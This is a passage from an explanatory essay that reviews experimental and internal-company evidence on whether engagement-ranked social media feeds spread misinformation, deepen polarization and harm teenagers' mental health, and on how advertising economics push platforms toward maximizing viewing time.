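During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the comparison group's feed changed partway through. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% after the election.

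Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. By a rough calculation, the emergency changes would explain a little under half of that gap if they had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout. On a scale where the chronological feed's share is 100, the ranked feed's share was 59 and would have been about 78 without the changes.

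The real fraction could be lower, because the drop began on November 3 and covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. It could also be higher, because a surge in election falsehoods may have hidden part of the effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and the dates when most of the 63 changes took effect aren't public.

In Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original authors agreed that readers shouldn't apply their results to the algorithms Facebook used at other times. They stood by their overall conclusions and noted that their paper had warned that algorithm changes might affect the interpretation. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Michael Wagner, the study's independent rapporteur, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

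The criticism seriously weakens any claim that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding on polarization less, because the two groups still saw quite different feeds, with more incivility in the ranked one, and their attitudes didn't diverge. It is possible, as Bagchi and colleagues argue, that other results might also fail to replicate under normal ranking.

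The episode also shows that Facebook's ranked feed combined predicted engagement with rules for demoting certain content, so it did not rank by engagement alone. A chronological feed removes both the engagement predictions and the demotion rules.

### Moving hostile posts down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the position of one kind of post rather than replacing the whole feed. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political. Each participant installed a browser extension that intercepted the For You feed before it appeared.

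A language model then checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. After three days with no changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, for a week. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

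The day after the experiment ended, the 1,256 people who completed it rated their feelings toward the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

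Piccardi and colleagues compare each of these changes to about three years' rise in American partisan animosity. This comparison makes the effects sound larger than they are, because the annual rise is tiny. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller.

Participants normally saw about 17 hostile posts a day. The extension removed over 90% of them for one group but raised exposure by only 23% for the other, yet the two effects were about the same size. Perhaps additional hostile posts matter more than the usual ones, or perhaps the estimates are imprecise.

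Nobody knows how long the change in feelings lasted, because the researchers didn't survey participants again. The effects on anger and sadness seem to have been brief. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by 4) while scrolling, but the differences didn't appear in the survey after the experiment.

A much longer trial has since found something similar. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to alter Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time for six months around the 2024 election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also demoted insults and moral outrage. The other three added news from credible outlets, posts that broke political stereotypes,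 or political posts likely to appeal to both parties.

Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own party. The 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' study measures only warmth towards the other party, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

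An effect this small warrants some suspicion. The study had ten main outcomes, and if they were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would reach the same level of significance by luck. But three of the ten reached that level, and all five feeds reduced polarization. The largest reductions came from adding news and from promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those who got the added news or the posts that broke stereotypes. Empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence didn't change.

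The effects on engagement were small and mixed. Participants with altered feeds spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Piccardi and colleagues had found no significant change in time spent on X, though their study could have missed a small one. If X could make its feed less divisive without losing viewing time, lock-in would be a poor explanation for why it hasn't. But these results come from volunteers on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

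### Turning the ranking on

In 2023 X let users choose between its ranked For You feed and a chronological Following feed. About a quarter of the participants in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) were already using the chronological feed. Unlike the Facebook researchers, the team could therefore test what happens when people start using the algorithm as well as when they stop.

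The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table compares those who switched feeds with those who started on the same feed and stayed there. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
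| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on significantly affected every outcome in the table except partisanship and affective polarization, while switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome. For example, about 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects were small and seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

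Three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a lack of data can't explain the difference between the two columns. If switching the algorithm off had reversed the effects of switching it on, the study would very probably have detected the reversal.

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It works as follows.

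1. The ranked feed shows users posts by strangers. Compared with the chronological feed, it contained 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. Conservative posts gained much more than liberal ones.
2. Some users follow the accounts they discover this way. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones.
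3. Followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. After seven weeks, conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who never had.
4. When people turn the algorithm off, they keep following these accounts and keep seeing their posts.

A chronological feed therefore still reflects earlier ranking, as it did in the Twitter audit. Users have adjusted to the algorithm in a way that outlasts it, so removing it wouldn't leave them where they would have been without it. This is a modest example of the adaptation that can entrench an objective.

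The explanation is plausible, but the study shows only that the algorithm changed both opinions and follows, not that the new follows caused the new opinions. The figure of 60% also comes from a subsample of at most 599 people. Participants had originally chosen their own feeds, and those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but these users may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a stronger desire for control.

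The conservative direction of the effect may be specific to X. Gauthier and colleagues note that it could depend on the owner's preferences, although earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, as expected from engagement ranking. But the experiment tested X's whole algorithm, so it can't show how much of the political effect came from optimizing for engagement.

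### What people know

Ranking seems to have little effect on political knowledge, though a feed that spreads less political material can leave people knowing less. The chronological feed didn't change political knowledge in the 2020 experiment. In another study from the same project, researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, and Reason's *Our news feeds ourselves* (2023) notes that this reduced political knowledge. Resharing spreads news as well as the falsehoods critics often blame it for.

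Adding news to a feed doesn't necessarily make people better informed either. One feed that Stray and colleagues tested included posts from 95 credible and politically varied news organizations. These posts made up as much as 15% of what participants saw, but the participants didn't score significantly better on questions about the news. Perhaps they scrolled past the stories, or already knew the main ones from elsewhere.

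Feeds may have more influence on what people believe about each other. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. The team recruited 2,000 partisan users around the 2024 election and compared three feeds over eight weeks: one ranked by engagement, one in chronological order, and one designed to give less weight to politically extreme users. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that the engagement feed amplified moral and emotional content.

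The engagement feed also made people worse at judging what other users consider acceptable. According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, participants underestimated how much toxic political content their peers would tolerate, whereas the usual worry is that people mistake a loud minority for the majority. The feed had no detectable effect on how extreme people's own positions were, according to the same summary. If so, this is another case of a feed changing what people see without making their views more extreme.

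### How these results can all be true

Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all hostile political posts and little else, whereas a chronological feed keeps any hostile posts written by accounts the user follows. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have offset each other. Hostile posts could therefore affect people's feelings even if switching to a chronological feed does not.

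The X experiment and the 2020 Facebook experiment also measured different attitudes. Neither found that the choice between a ranked and a chronological feed changed affective polarization. The effects on X were on opinions about current events and policy priorities. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such opinions shift more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. Most people have known for years which party they dislike, but they may not have a settled view of a new criminal investigation.

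Participants' histories also matter. The Facebook experiment only switched the algorithm off, and doing that on X had no political effect either. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people already followed explain both results. They add that this could explain why a 2018 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook did reduce polarization, since those people no longer saw the accounts they followed. But nobody has tested this explanation on Facebook, where many connections are friends and relatives whom people would have added without an algorithm.

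### Effects on a whole society

Any individual effects are small, which gives some support to the view that companies keep engagement ranking because its harms are minor. But this evidence concerns only the left-hand bracket of the formula, and we can infer almost nothing from it about the size of the right-hand one.

Stray and colleagues expect that changing everyone's feed would reduce polarization more than their experiment did. They cite related experiments in which less polarized users went on to like and share less polarizing content, which would improve other people's feeds. People who write posts would also have a reason to write differently if constructive posts reached more people, just as some political parties have adapted their messages to engagement ranking. These are reasonable arguments about the direction of the effect, but they don't provide an estimate of its size.

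Stray and colleagues report that affective polarization in the United States has risen by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades. Facebook launched its News Feed only in 2006, so something else must have started the trend. Ranking could still have sped it up, but a comparison over time can't separate its effect from those of cable news, changes in the parties and everything else that happened in the same years.

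A better test would change the ranking for everyone in some randomly chosen regions and compare those regions with the rest over several years. It would still miss effects on national politicians and media, who address every region at once. It would also need the platform's cooperation, because a browser extension only changes the feeds of people who install it.

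## Does engagement ranking harm mental health, especially among teenagers?

People who call social media bad for mental health may be blaming the platform as a whole, which lets strangers message children and lets students see the parties they missed. They may also be blaming particular features, such as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications or public like counts, or the ranking objective, which does harm if posts that draw engagement also make people feel worse. Evidence against a platform isn't necessarily evidence against its ranking, because a company could replace the objective and leave the platform's other harms unchanged.

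Features such as autoplay are hard to separate completely from ranking objectives, because companies often judge both by the same engagement metrics. Autoplay would remain if a company replaced its scoring formula, but the company might eventually remove it after changing how it measures success.

The table shows what researchers can learn from each kind of comparison.

| What changes | What the comparison measures |
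|---|---|
| People give up an app | The whole platform, compared with whatever they do instead |
| A platform arrives in a community | The whole platform as it was then, including its effects on people who don't use it |
| Like counts disappear | One feature |
| A chronological feed replaces a ranked one | The ranking, including any rules for demoting posts |

Nearly all the causal research on mental health concerns whole platforms.

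### Giving up Facebook or Instagram

In 2018 the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, with two colleagues, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the US midterm elections. Their paper, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), reports that quitting reduced polarization and improved subjective well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. People who felt worse at the start gained more well-being.

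*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2025) reports a later, much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the app for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone would feel part of a deactivation study. After the election, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

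Quitting Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. Averaged over both apps and all three questions, the improvement is equivalent to about one person in 26 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested, as Reason (2025) pointed out in criticizing a post on X that promoted the findings.

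Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from quitting Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations, which fits the common worry about young women. But quitting Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger users. The team hadn't planned either comparison, so both need replication.

People who quit Instagram or Facebook spent much of the freed time on other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, which also ranked posts by predicted engagement. Those who quit Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on phone apps hardly changed. Those who quit Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, and their total fell by only 9. If all such feeds were equally harmful, swapping one for another would reveal almost none of the harm. For the same reason, it is hard to attribute a benefit from quitting Instagram to escaping engagement ranking.

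The election may also have mattered. People who returned to their accounts after a week felt 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse around the election than before it, and staying off longer prevented more than half of that drop. But people who were more active in politics didn't benefit significantly more. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who did knew which group they were in.

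For the average adult volunteer, these results fit the explanation that the harms are small, though the improvement on Facebook was probably real.

### When Facebook reached the colleges

In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied Facebook's first years to get closer to showing what happens when everyone around a person uses a platform. An experiment on scattered volunteers can't show this. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages until it opened to the public in September 2006. The economists matched the opening dates at 775 colleges with a national student health survey with more than 430,000 responses.

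The study compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that gained Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same. This removes the effect of fixed differences between colleges and of anything that affected all students alike, such as a recession. The comparison can still mislead if mental health was already changing differently at the two groups of colleges. That was a reasonable concern because selective colleges got Facebook earlier and their students already had worse mental health, but the result held up in several checks for such trends.

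Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. If 25 of every 100 students had depression beforehand, an effect of this size would raise that to about 27. The effect was strongest among students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics made them more prone to mental illness. It also seemed to grow the longer students had access.

Braghieri and colleagues think the main cause was unfavourable comparison with other students. Students who lived off campus, had less money or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority suffered more, and Facebook's arrival changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. The researchers found no significant evidence that losing control of their internet use harmed students.

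Engagement ranking can't have caused the harm the study found among students, because Facebook had no News Feed at the time. It also lacked general photo sharing. The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) notes that the US Surgeon General's advisory on social media and young people cited the study. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm students without a ranking algorithm. A ranked feed might make students' comparisons with their classmates more harmful if enviable posts draw more engagement, or it might reduce those comparisons by showing strangers' posts instead.

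### The dispute over teenagers

Both deactivation experiments excluded anyone under 18, and the college study provides little evidence about 13-year-olds. The evidence on teenagers is therefore weaker, and experts disagree about how to interpret it.

The psychologist Jean Twenge argued in *iGen* (2017) that smartphones and social media had made a generation less happy, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made a similar case in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Zach Rausch (2026) make two separate claims: that social media products are unsafe for teenagers today, and that they caused much of the rise in teenage mental illness during the 2010s. Haidt and Rausch acknowledge that they are arguing for the prosecution, and they ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, where the more probable account wins.

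Some of their evidence is hardly disputed. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the past week. This harm is serious, but it seems to result more from private messages and contact with strangers than from the order of posts in a feed.

The fiercer argument is about depression and anxiety. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in which those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than one. But in 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology explained 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Eating potatoes explained about as much, according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*.

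These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Suppose half of all teenagers are heavy users and half are light users, and that 20% of heavy users have depression, compared with 10% of light users. Heavy users then have twice the risk, but group membership explains only 2% of the variation in who is depressed. The results also depend on what is measured. In a 2022 review of 226 studies, Jeff Hancock and colleagues found essentially no correlation between social media use and a broad measure of well-being (0.01), but found correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. Haidt and Rausch reasonably object to averages that hide these correlations.

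But correlations can't show whether social media use or mental health problems came first. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *Nature* in 2024 that young people with existing mental health problems use social media more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited don't support an effect that runs only from poor mental health to social media use, and they point to research on 6,595 American adolescents in which heavy use predicted later symptoms. A more recent large study of teenagers in Manchester detected no effect, according to Platformer.

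Allcott and colleagues give a reason to discount this evidence on both sides. They applied the usual non-experimental methods, including ones that follow people over time, to their own data and compared the results with those of their experiment. The non-experimental estimates were off in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

The two sides also cite different averages from randomized trials. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist, pooled 27 experiments and found a benefit of 0.088 standard deviations from reducing social media use, with a confidence interval that included zero. Critics who reanalysed his data found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse (by 0.175) while longer ones helped (by 0.156), perhaps because people first experience something like withdrawal. This is plausible, though it is easy to find a favourable subset once the results are known.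 Haidt and Rausch prefer a later review of 32 trials, which found improvements of 0.19 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety.

Those 32 trials had 5,544 participants in total, or about 170 each. Small trials give noisy results, and journals tend to publish the striking ones. In the 2020 experiments, more than 31,000 people completed the final survey, and the effects were about a quarter as large. This is some reason to suspect that the averages from small trials are too high, but the effects may also have been smaller because Allcott and colleagues asked people to quit only one app and their participants were often older.

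Small average effects can still matter. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale on which about 7.7% of people score low enough to suggest clinical depression. Moving everyone up by 0.22 standard deviations, the average benefit for well-being in the 32 trials, would cut that share by about a third, to about 5%. Using the Facebook effect of 0.060 instead would cut it by about a ninth, to 6.8%. Both figures assume that everyone shifts equally, which nobody has shown, but even a reduction of a ninth would be a lot of people.

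In the 2023 report *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that existing research didn't support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The committee accepted that social media can harm or help individuals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the report to the US Senate. Haidt and Rausch complain that the report relied on Hancock's broad average. Their better reply is that failing to prove a population-wide effect doesn't show that a product is safe for an individual child.

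The sceptics' best argument about historical trends is that they differ by region. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) point out in the *Executive summary* of the World Happiness Report that young people have become much less happy in North America and Western Europe, but that elsewhere their happiness hasn't fallen relative to that of adults, even though social media is just as common there. Haidt and Rausch counter that life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. Both can be true, because a survey of 15-year-olds doesn't cover adults. Still, if social media is a major cause, something must explain why its effects differ so much between regions.

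Haidt and Rausch's best argument is that short trials miss the largest effects, because a teenager who quits alone still has friends who are all online, and a few weeks off in adulthood can't undo years of heavy use during puberty. This may well be right, but it doesn't show how large the missing effects are. The college study captured effects on a whole community, and its estimate was only modestly larger than those from trials of individuals. But students in 2005 weren't spending five hours a day on TikTok, so the comparison is weak evidence about teenagers now.

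### What the companies found

Internal research can show whether the companies knew of a flaw, which is the first test of lock-in. *Mountains of Evidence*, a post on Haidt's site After Babel, introduces a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies. The studies became public through whistleblowers and lawsuits, so they probably overrepresent the findings that look worst for the company.

Many studies of this question are surveys. Facebook estimated that 12.5% of its users engaged in compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. In another survey, one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22% said it made them better. Meta has said this question covered only girls who already reported such issues. In a survey of more than 50,000 Instagram users in ten countries, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made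 them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users.

Such surveys are useful for finding problems, but a girl who feels worse after using Instagram can't observe how she would have felt without it. Estimates of compulsive use also depend heavily on the definition. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Britt (2026) asked how the company classifies "problematic use" and what share of its users under 18 it affects.

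In 2020, Meta also ran an experiment, Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of deactivating Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) cites internal documents reporting that people who quit for a week felt less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. School districts suing Meta allege in the filings that the company called off further work and said the findings were tainted by the "existing media narrative". One employee compared burying the results to the conduct of tobacco companies.

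Meta has blamed flaws in the study's design, and the senator asks in the letter what stopped it from fixing them and trying again. Outsiders can't judge whether the flaws were serious without knowing the design or the effect sizes. Participants who knew they were taking a break from a widely criticized company might well have expected to feel better. But the same objection applies to the deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which also found that people felt better after a break. Meta employees helped write that paper, and Meta had agreed in advance that it couldn't block it.

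Project Mercury suggests that Meta had evidence of harm from Facebook as a whole, but the documents most relevant to the objective are internal warnings about metrics. A senior data scientist at Meta, quoted by Haidt and Rausch, wrote that some users seemed addicted and feared that "driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive" while doing little extra for users. Sessions are visits to the app, so the scientist was criticizing the success measure itself. An internal email also described the company's overall goal as "total teen time spent". These remarks show that some employees saw the flaw, but not that executives accepted it.

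The companies also studied remedies that left the ranking alone. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) describes a Meta programme that, from late 2019, tested hiding like counts to reduce teenagers' stress. According to internal documents, Meta also hoped to improve its reputation. Such a test isolates one feature. In a 2026 legal settlement, Meta agreed to hide like counts from teenagers by default, Platformer reported. Another Meta project, run with the University of Chicago, found that parental supervision, including time limits, had little effect on teenagers' compulsive use (ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026)). Teenagers with stressful lives found it harder to regulate their use, so some heavy use is probably a symptom of other problems.

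### The first results from age limits

In December 2025 Australia began requiring major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. In principle this is a better test than paying individuals to quit, because whole groups of friends would leave together. But Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a *British Medical Journal* study of 408 adolescents in which more than 85% of those under 16 still used the restricted platforms after three months, some through fake or borrowed accounts.

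Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports similar data from Australia's online safety regulator. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% between December and March, but the share using social media at all fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

These evaluations measure use, and it's too early to expect much from data on mental health. If every teenager who stopped using social media had gained 0.2 standard deviations in mental health, a fall of 4.4 percentage points in use would raise the average by about 0.009 standard deviations, which is too little for an ordinary survey to detect. A lack of improvement in Australia would therefore be almost no evidence yet on whether social media is harmful. Even a clear improvement would be evidence about whole platforms rather than ranking, because the law removes access to friends,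 messages and the feed together.

### How much of the harm comes from ranking?

We can't confidently attribute any of the measured mental health harm to engagement ranking. The deactivation experiments didn't separate the effects of ranking from those of everything else on the platform, and the college study found harm without any ranking. These results don't show that ranking is harmless, and there are several reasons to suspect that it contributes.

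The Twitter audit and the experiment that moved hostile posts down on X both found that engagement ranking affects how people feel while scrolling. But those studies detected only passing moods in adults.

Ranking also keeps people on the app for longer. In the 2020 election project, switching to a chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about a fifth. If harm were proportional to time spent, the time added by ranking would account for a fifth of the 0.060 standard deviations that people gained by quitting, or 0.012. A gain of that size would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 50.5th. For Instagram, where time fell by a tenth, the figure would be 0.004 standard deviations. These rough estimates ignore any harm from the choice of posts, and harm may not be proportional to time, since heavier users didn't benefit significantly more from quitting.

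An average could also hide serious harm to a few people. A system that predicts engagement from past behaviour will tend to show more posts about dieting or self-harm to a teenager who lingers on them, whether out of distress or curiosity. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) reviews research in which users said that algorithmic feeds triggered or worsened their mental health problems, and other research in which such feeds helped people find support and learn from those with similar illnesses. Showing vulnerable teenagers more of these posts is probably the most plausible way for ranking to do severe harm, but the evidence comes largely from users' own accounts, and nobody has a good estimate of how often it happens.

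Comparisons between platforms are also suggestive. World Happiness Report's *International evidence on happiness and social media* (2026) finds that in Latin America, people who use platforms built for social connection tend to be happier, while heavy users of algorithmically curated ones tend to be less happy. These are associations, and the platforms differ in far more than their ranking. Messaging apps connect people with friends and family, and unhappy people may turn to video feeds because they have fewer of both.

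A direct test would randomly assign teenagers to feeds that differ only in their ranking objective, not in notifications, autoplay or like counts, and track their mental health for a year or more. It would need parental consent, careful monitoring and enough participants to detect effects on the most vulnerable. Platforms already run A/B tests, so they have most of the tools this would require.

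## Do advertising and competition force platforms to maximize engagement?

A company that made its feed less engaging would expect to lose money, however much harm engagement ranking does. If the loss were large, or if users spent the freed time on rival platforms, advertising and competition could keep the company maximizing engagement even when its leaders wanted a different objective. The strength of this pressure depends on how much revenue changes with viewing time and where users go when they leave.

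### How viewing time becomes revenue

The big feeds are free to use, and their owners earn most of their money from advertising. That revenue is a product of four quantities:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{users} \times \text{hours per user} \times \text{ads per hour} \times \text{price per ad}$$

Engagement ranking mainly increases the hours people spend on a platform. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in FTC v. Meta, an antitrust case, quotes a witness as saying "we show a certain number of ads per hour", so fewer hours mean fewer ads.

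Platforms set the price of an ad by auctioning each slot in a user's feed. Suppose a shoe shop will pay $40 for a sale, and the system estimates that this viewer has a 0.02% chance of buying. A guitar school will pay $10 for a sign-up, and the viewer has an estimated 0.1% chance of signing up. The slot is worth 0.8 cents to the shop and 1 cent to the school, so the school can outbid the shop. If the viewer has been watching guitar lessons and the system doubles its estimate for the school, the slot is worth 2 cents to the school. Behavioural data therefore raises the price of ads, and platforms use much of the same data to rank posts.

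The court found that Meta charges less for ads it expects the user to find engaging and relevant. Meta also sets the number of ads separately for each person, and shows more to people it predicts will keep scrolling anyway.

### What a 10% fall in viewing time would cost

A hypothetical platform has 100 million daily users who each spend half an hour a day on it. If it shows each user 60 ads an hour at half a cent each, it sells 3 billion ads a day for $15 million. If viewing time falls by 10% and nothing else changes, it sells 2.7 billion ads for $13.5 million, so revenue also falls by 10%.

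But prices may rise, because advertisers are now bidding for fewer slots. Let $\varepsilon$ be the percentage by which advertisers cut the number of ads they buy when the price rises by 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is constant and the platform sells $Q$ ads, its revenue is proportional to $Q^{1-1/\varepsilon}$.

| Advertisers' sensitivity to price ($\varepsilon$) | Change in price per ad | Daily revenue | Change in revenue |
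|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (price fixed) | 0 | $13.5 million | −10% |
| 4 | +2.7% | $13.9 million | −7.6% |
| 2 | +5.4% | $14.2 million | −5.1% |
| 1 | +11.1% | $15.0 million | 0 |
| 0.5 | +23.5% | $16.7 million | +11.1% |

Which row applies depends on whether one platform cuts viewing time or all of them do. If one platform does it alone, many of its users will spend the freed time on rival apps, which also sell ads. The total supply of ad space hardly changes and advertisers can follow the users, so the platform is probably near the top of the table. If every platform cut viewing time, advertisers would have fewer alternatives, and the industry would be further down. All the companies might even earn more after a common cut, though each would lose by cutting alone.

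A rule that bound every company might therefore cost each of them much less than a voluntary change would cost a company acting alone. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) mentions Meta's $18 billion settlement with 48 US states, some terms of which depend on what Meta's rivals do.

Profits would fall by a larger percentage than revenue, because most of a platform's costs don't depend on how long people scroll. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that Meta made $22.88 billion in operating income in the third quarter of 2026, before a large legal charge, on advertising revenue of $63.06 billion. With costs unchanged, a 10% fall in advertising revenue would have removed $6.3 billion, or more than a quarter of that operating income. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the loss would have been $3.2 billion, or about a seventh. For comparison,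 the chronological feed in the 2020 experiment cut time on Facebook by about a fifth.

A company could make up some of the loss by showing more ads. To fit the same number of ads into 10% less time, it would have to show 11% more per hour. That might not drive many people away: when Facebook removed ads entirely for a small group of users, they spent only 7% more time on it. But if extra ads had so little downside, Meta would presumably be showing them already. They probably lower the price of other ads, or reduce the attention people give each one.

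The example also treats every minute alike. Advertisers mostly want results such as purchases, and the last half-hour of a late-night session may produce few of them. If a better feed mainly removed time like that, it would cost less than the table suggests.

### What companies tell investors

Meta's advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 26% higher than a year earlier. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), Meta showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each. Its daily users grew only 3%, to 3.64 billion, so the average user saw about 7% more ads. Meta doesn't say how much of this came from longer viewing and how much from fitting more ads into each hour. Its revenue was about 19 cents per daily user per day.

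We can't estimate $\varepsilon$ from these figures because supply and price both rose, which happens when demand grows or ads get better at selling things. Both also rose in 2025, when Meta reported 12% more ads at prices 9% higher. The court cites testimony that the "vast majority" of Meta's projected revenue growth comes from making ads more relevant. Longer viewing is therefore not Meta's only way to raise revenue, and may not be its main one.

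Meta's executives still present longer viewing to investors as a success. In October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that better recommendations had led to 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, Meta's rival to X (Meta, 2025). He described the recommended posts as higher in quality and more relevant, and cited the extra time as evidence. Reels, Meta's short videos, were earning money at an annual rate of more than $50 billion, so a 1% change in viewing time could be worth about $500 million a year.

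A year later, *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that time per Instagram user had reached a record. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said ranking changes had raised time on Instagram Reels by over 4% in the quarter. These included a model that ranks a sequence of videos together instead of scoring each separately, and more detailed data on viewing time.

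YouTube's advertising revenue grew by 13% in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), which would bring it to about $11 billion for the quarter. In 2025, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of YouTube's owner Alphabet, said that YouTube's short videos already earned more per hour in the United States than ads in its ordinary videos did (StreamTV Insider, *YouTube posts Q3 ad revenue growth*).

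TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is private and doesn't publish comparable accounts. TikTok had more than 170 million monthly users in the United States at the start of 2025. EMARKETER's *How TikTok and YouTube helped Meta beat FTC antitrust case* estimates that US adults spent an average of 19 minutes a day on TikTok in 2023, compared with 38 on Facebook and Instagram together and 35 on YouTube. It forecasts that YouTube will reach 44 minutes by 2027 while the others barely change.

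### What happened after TikTok arrived

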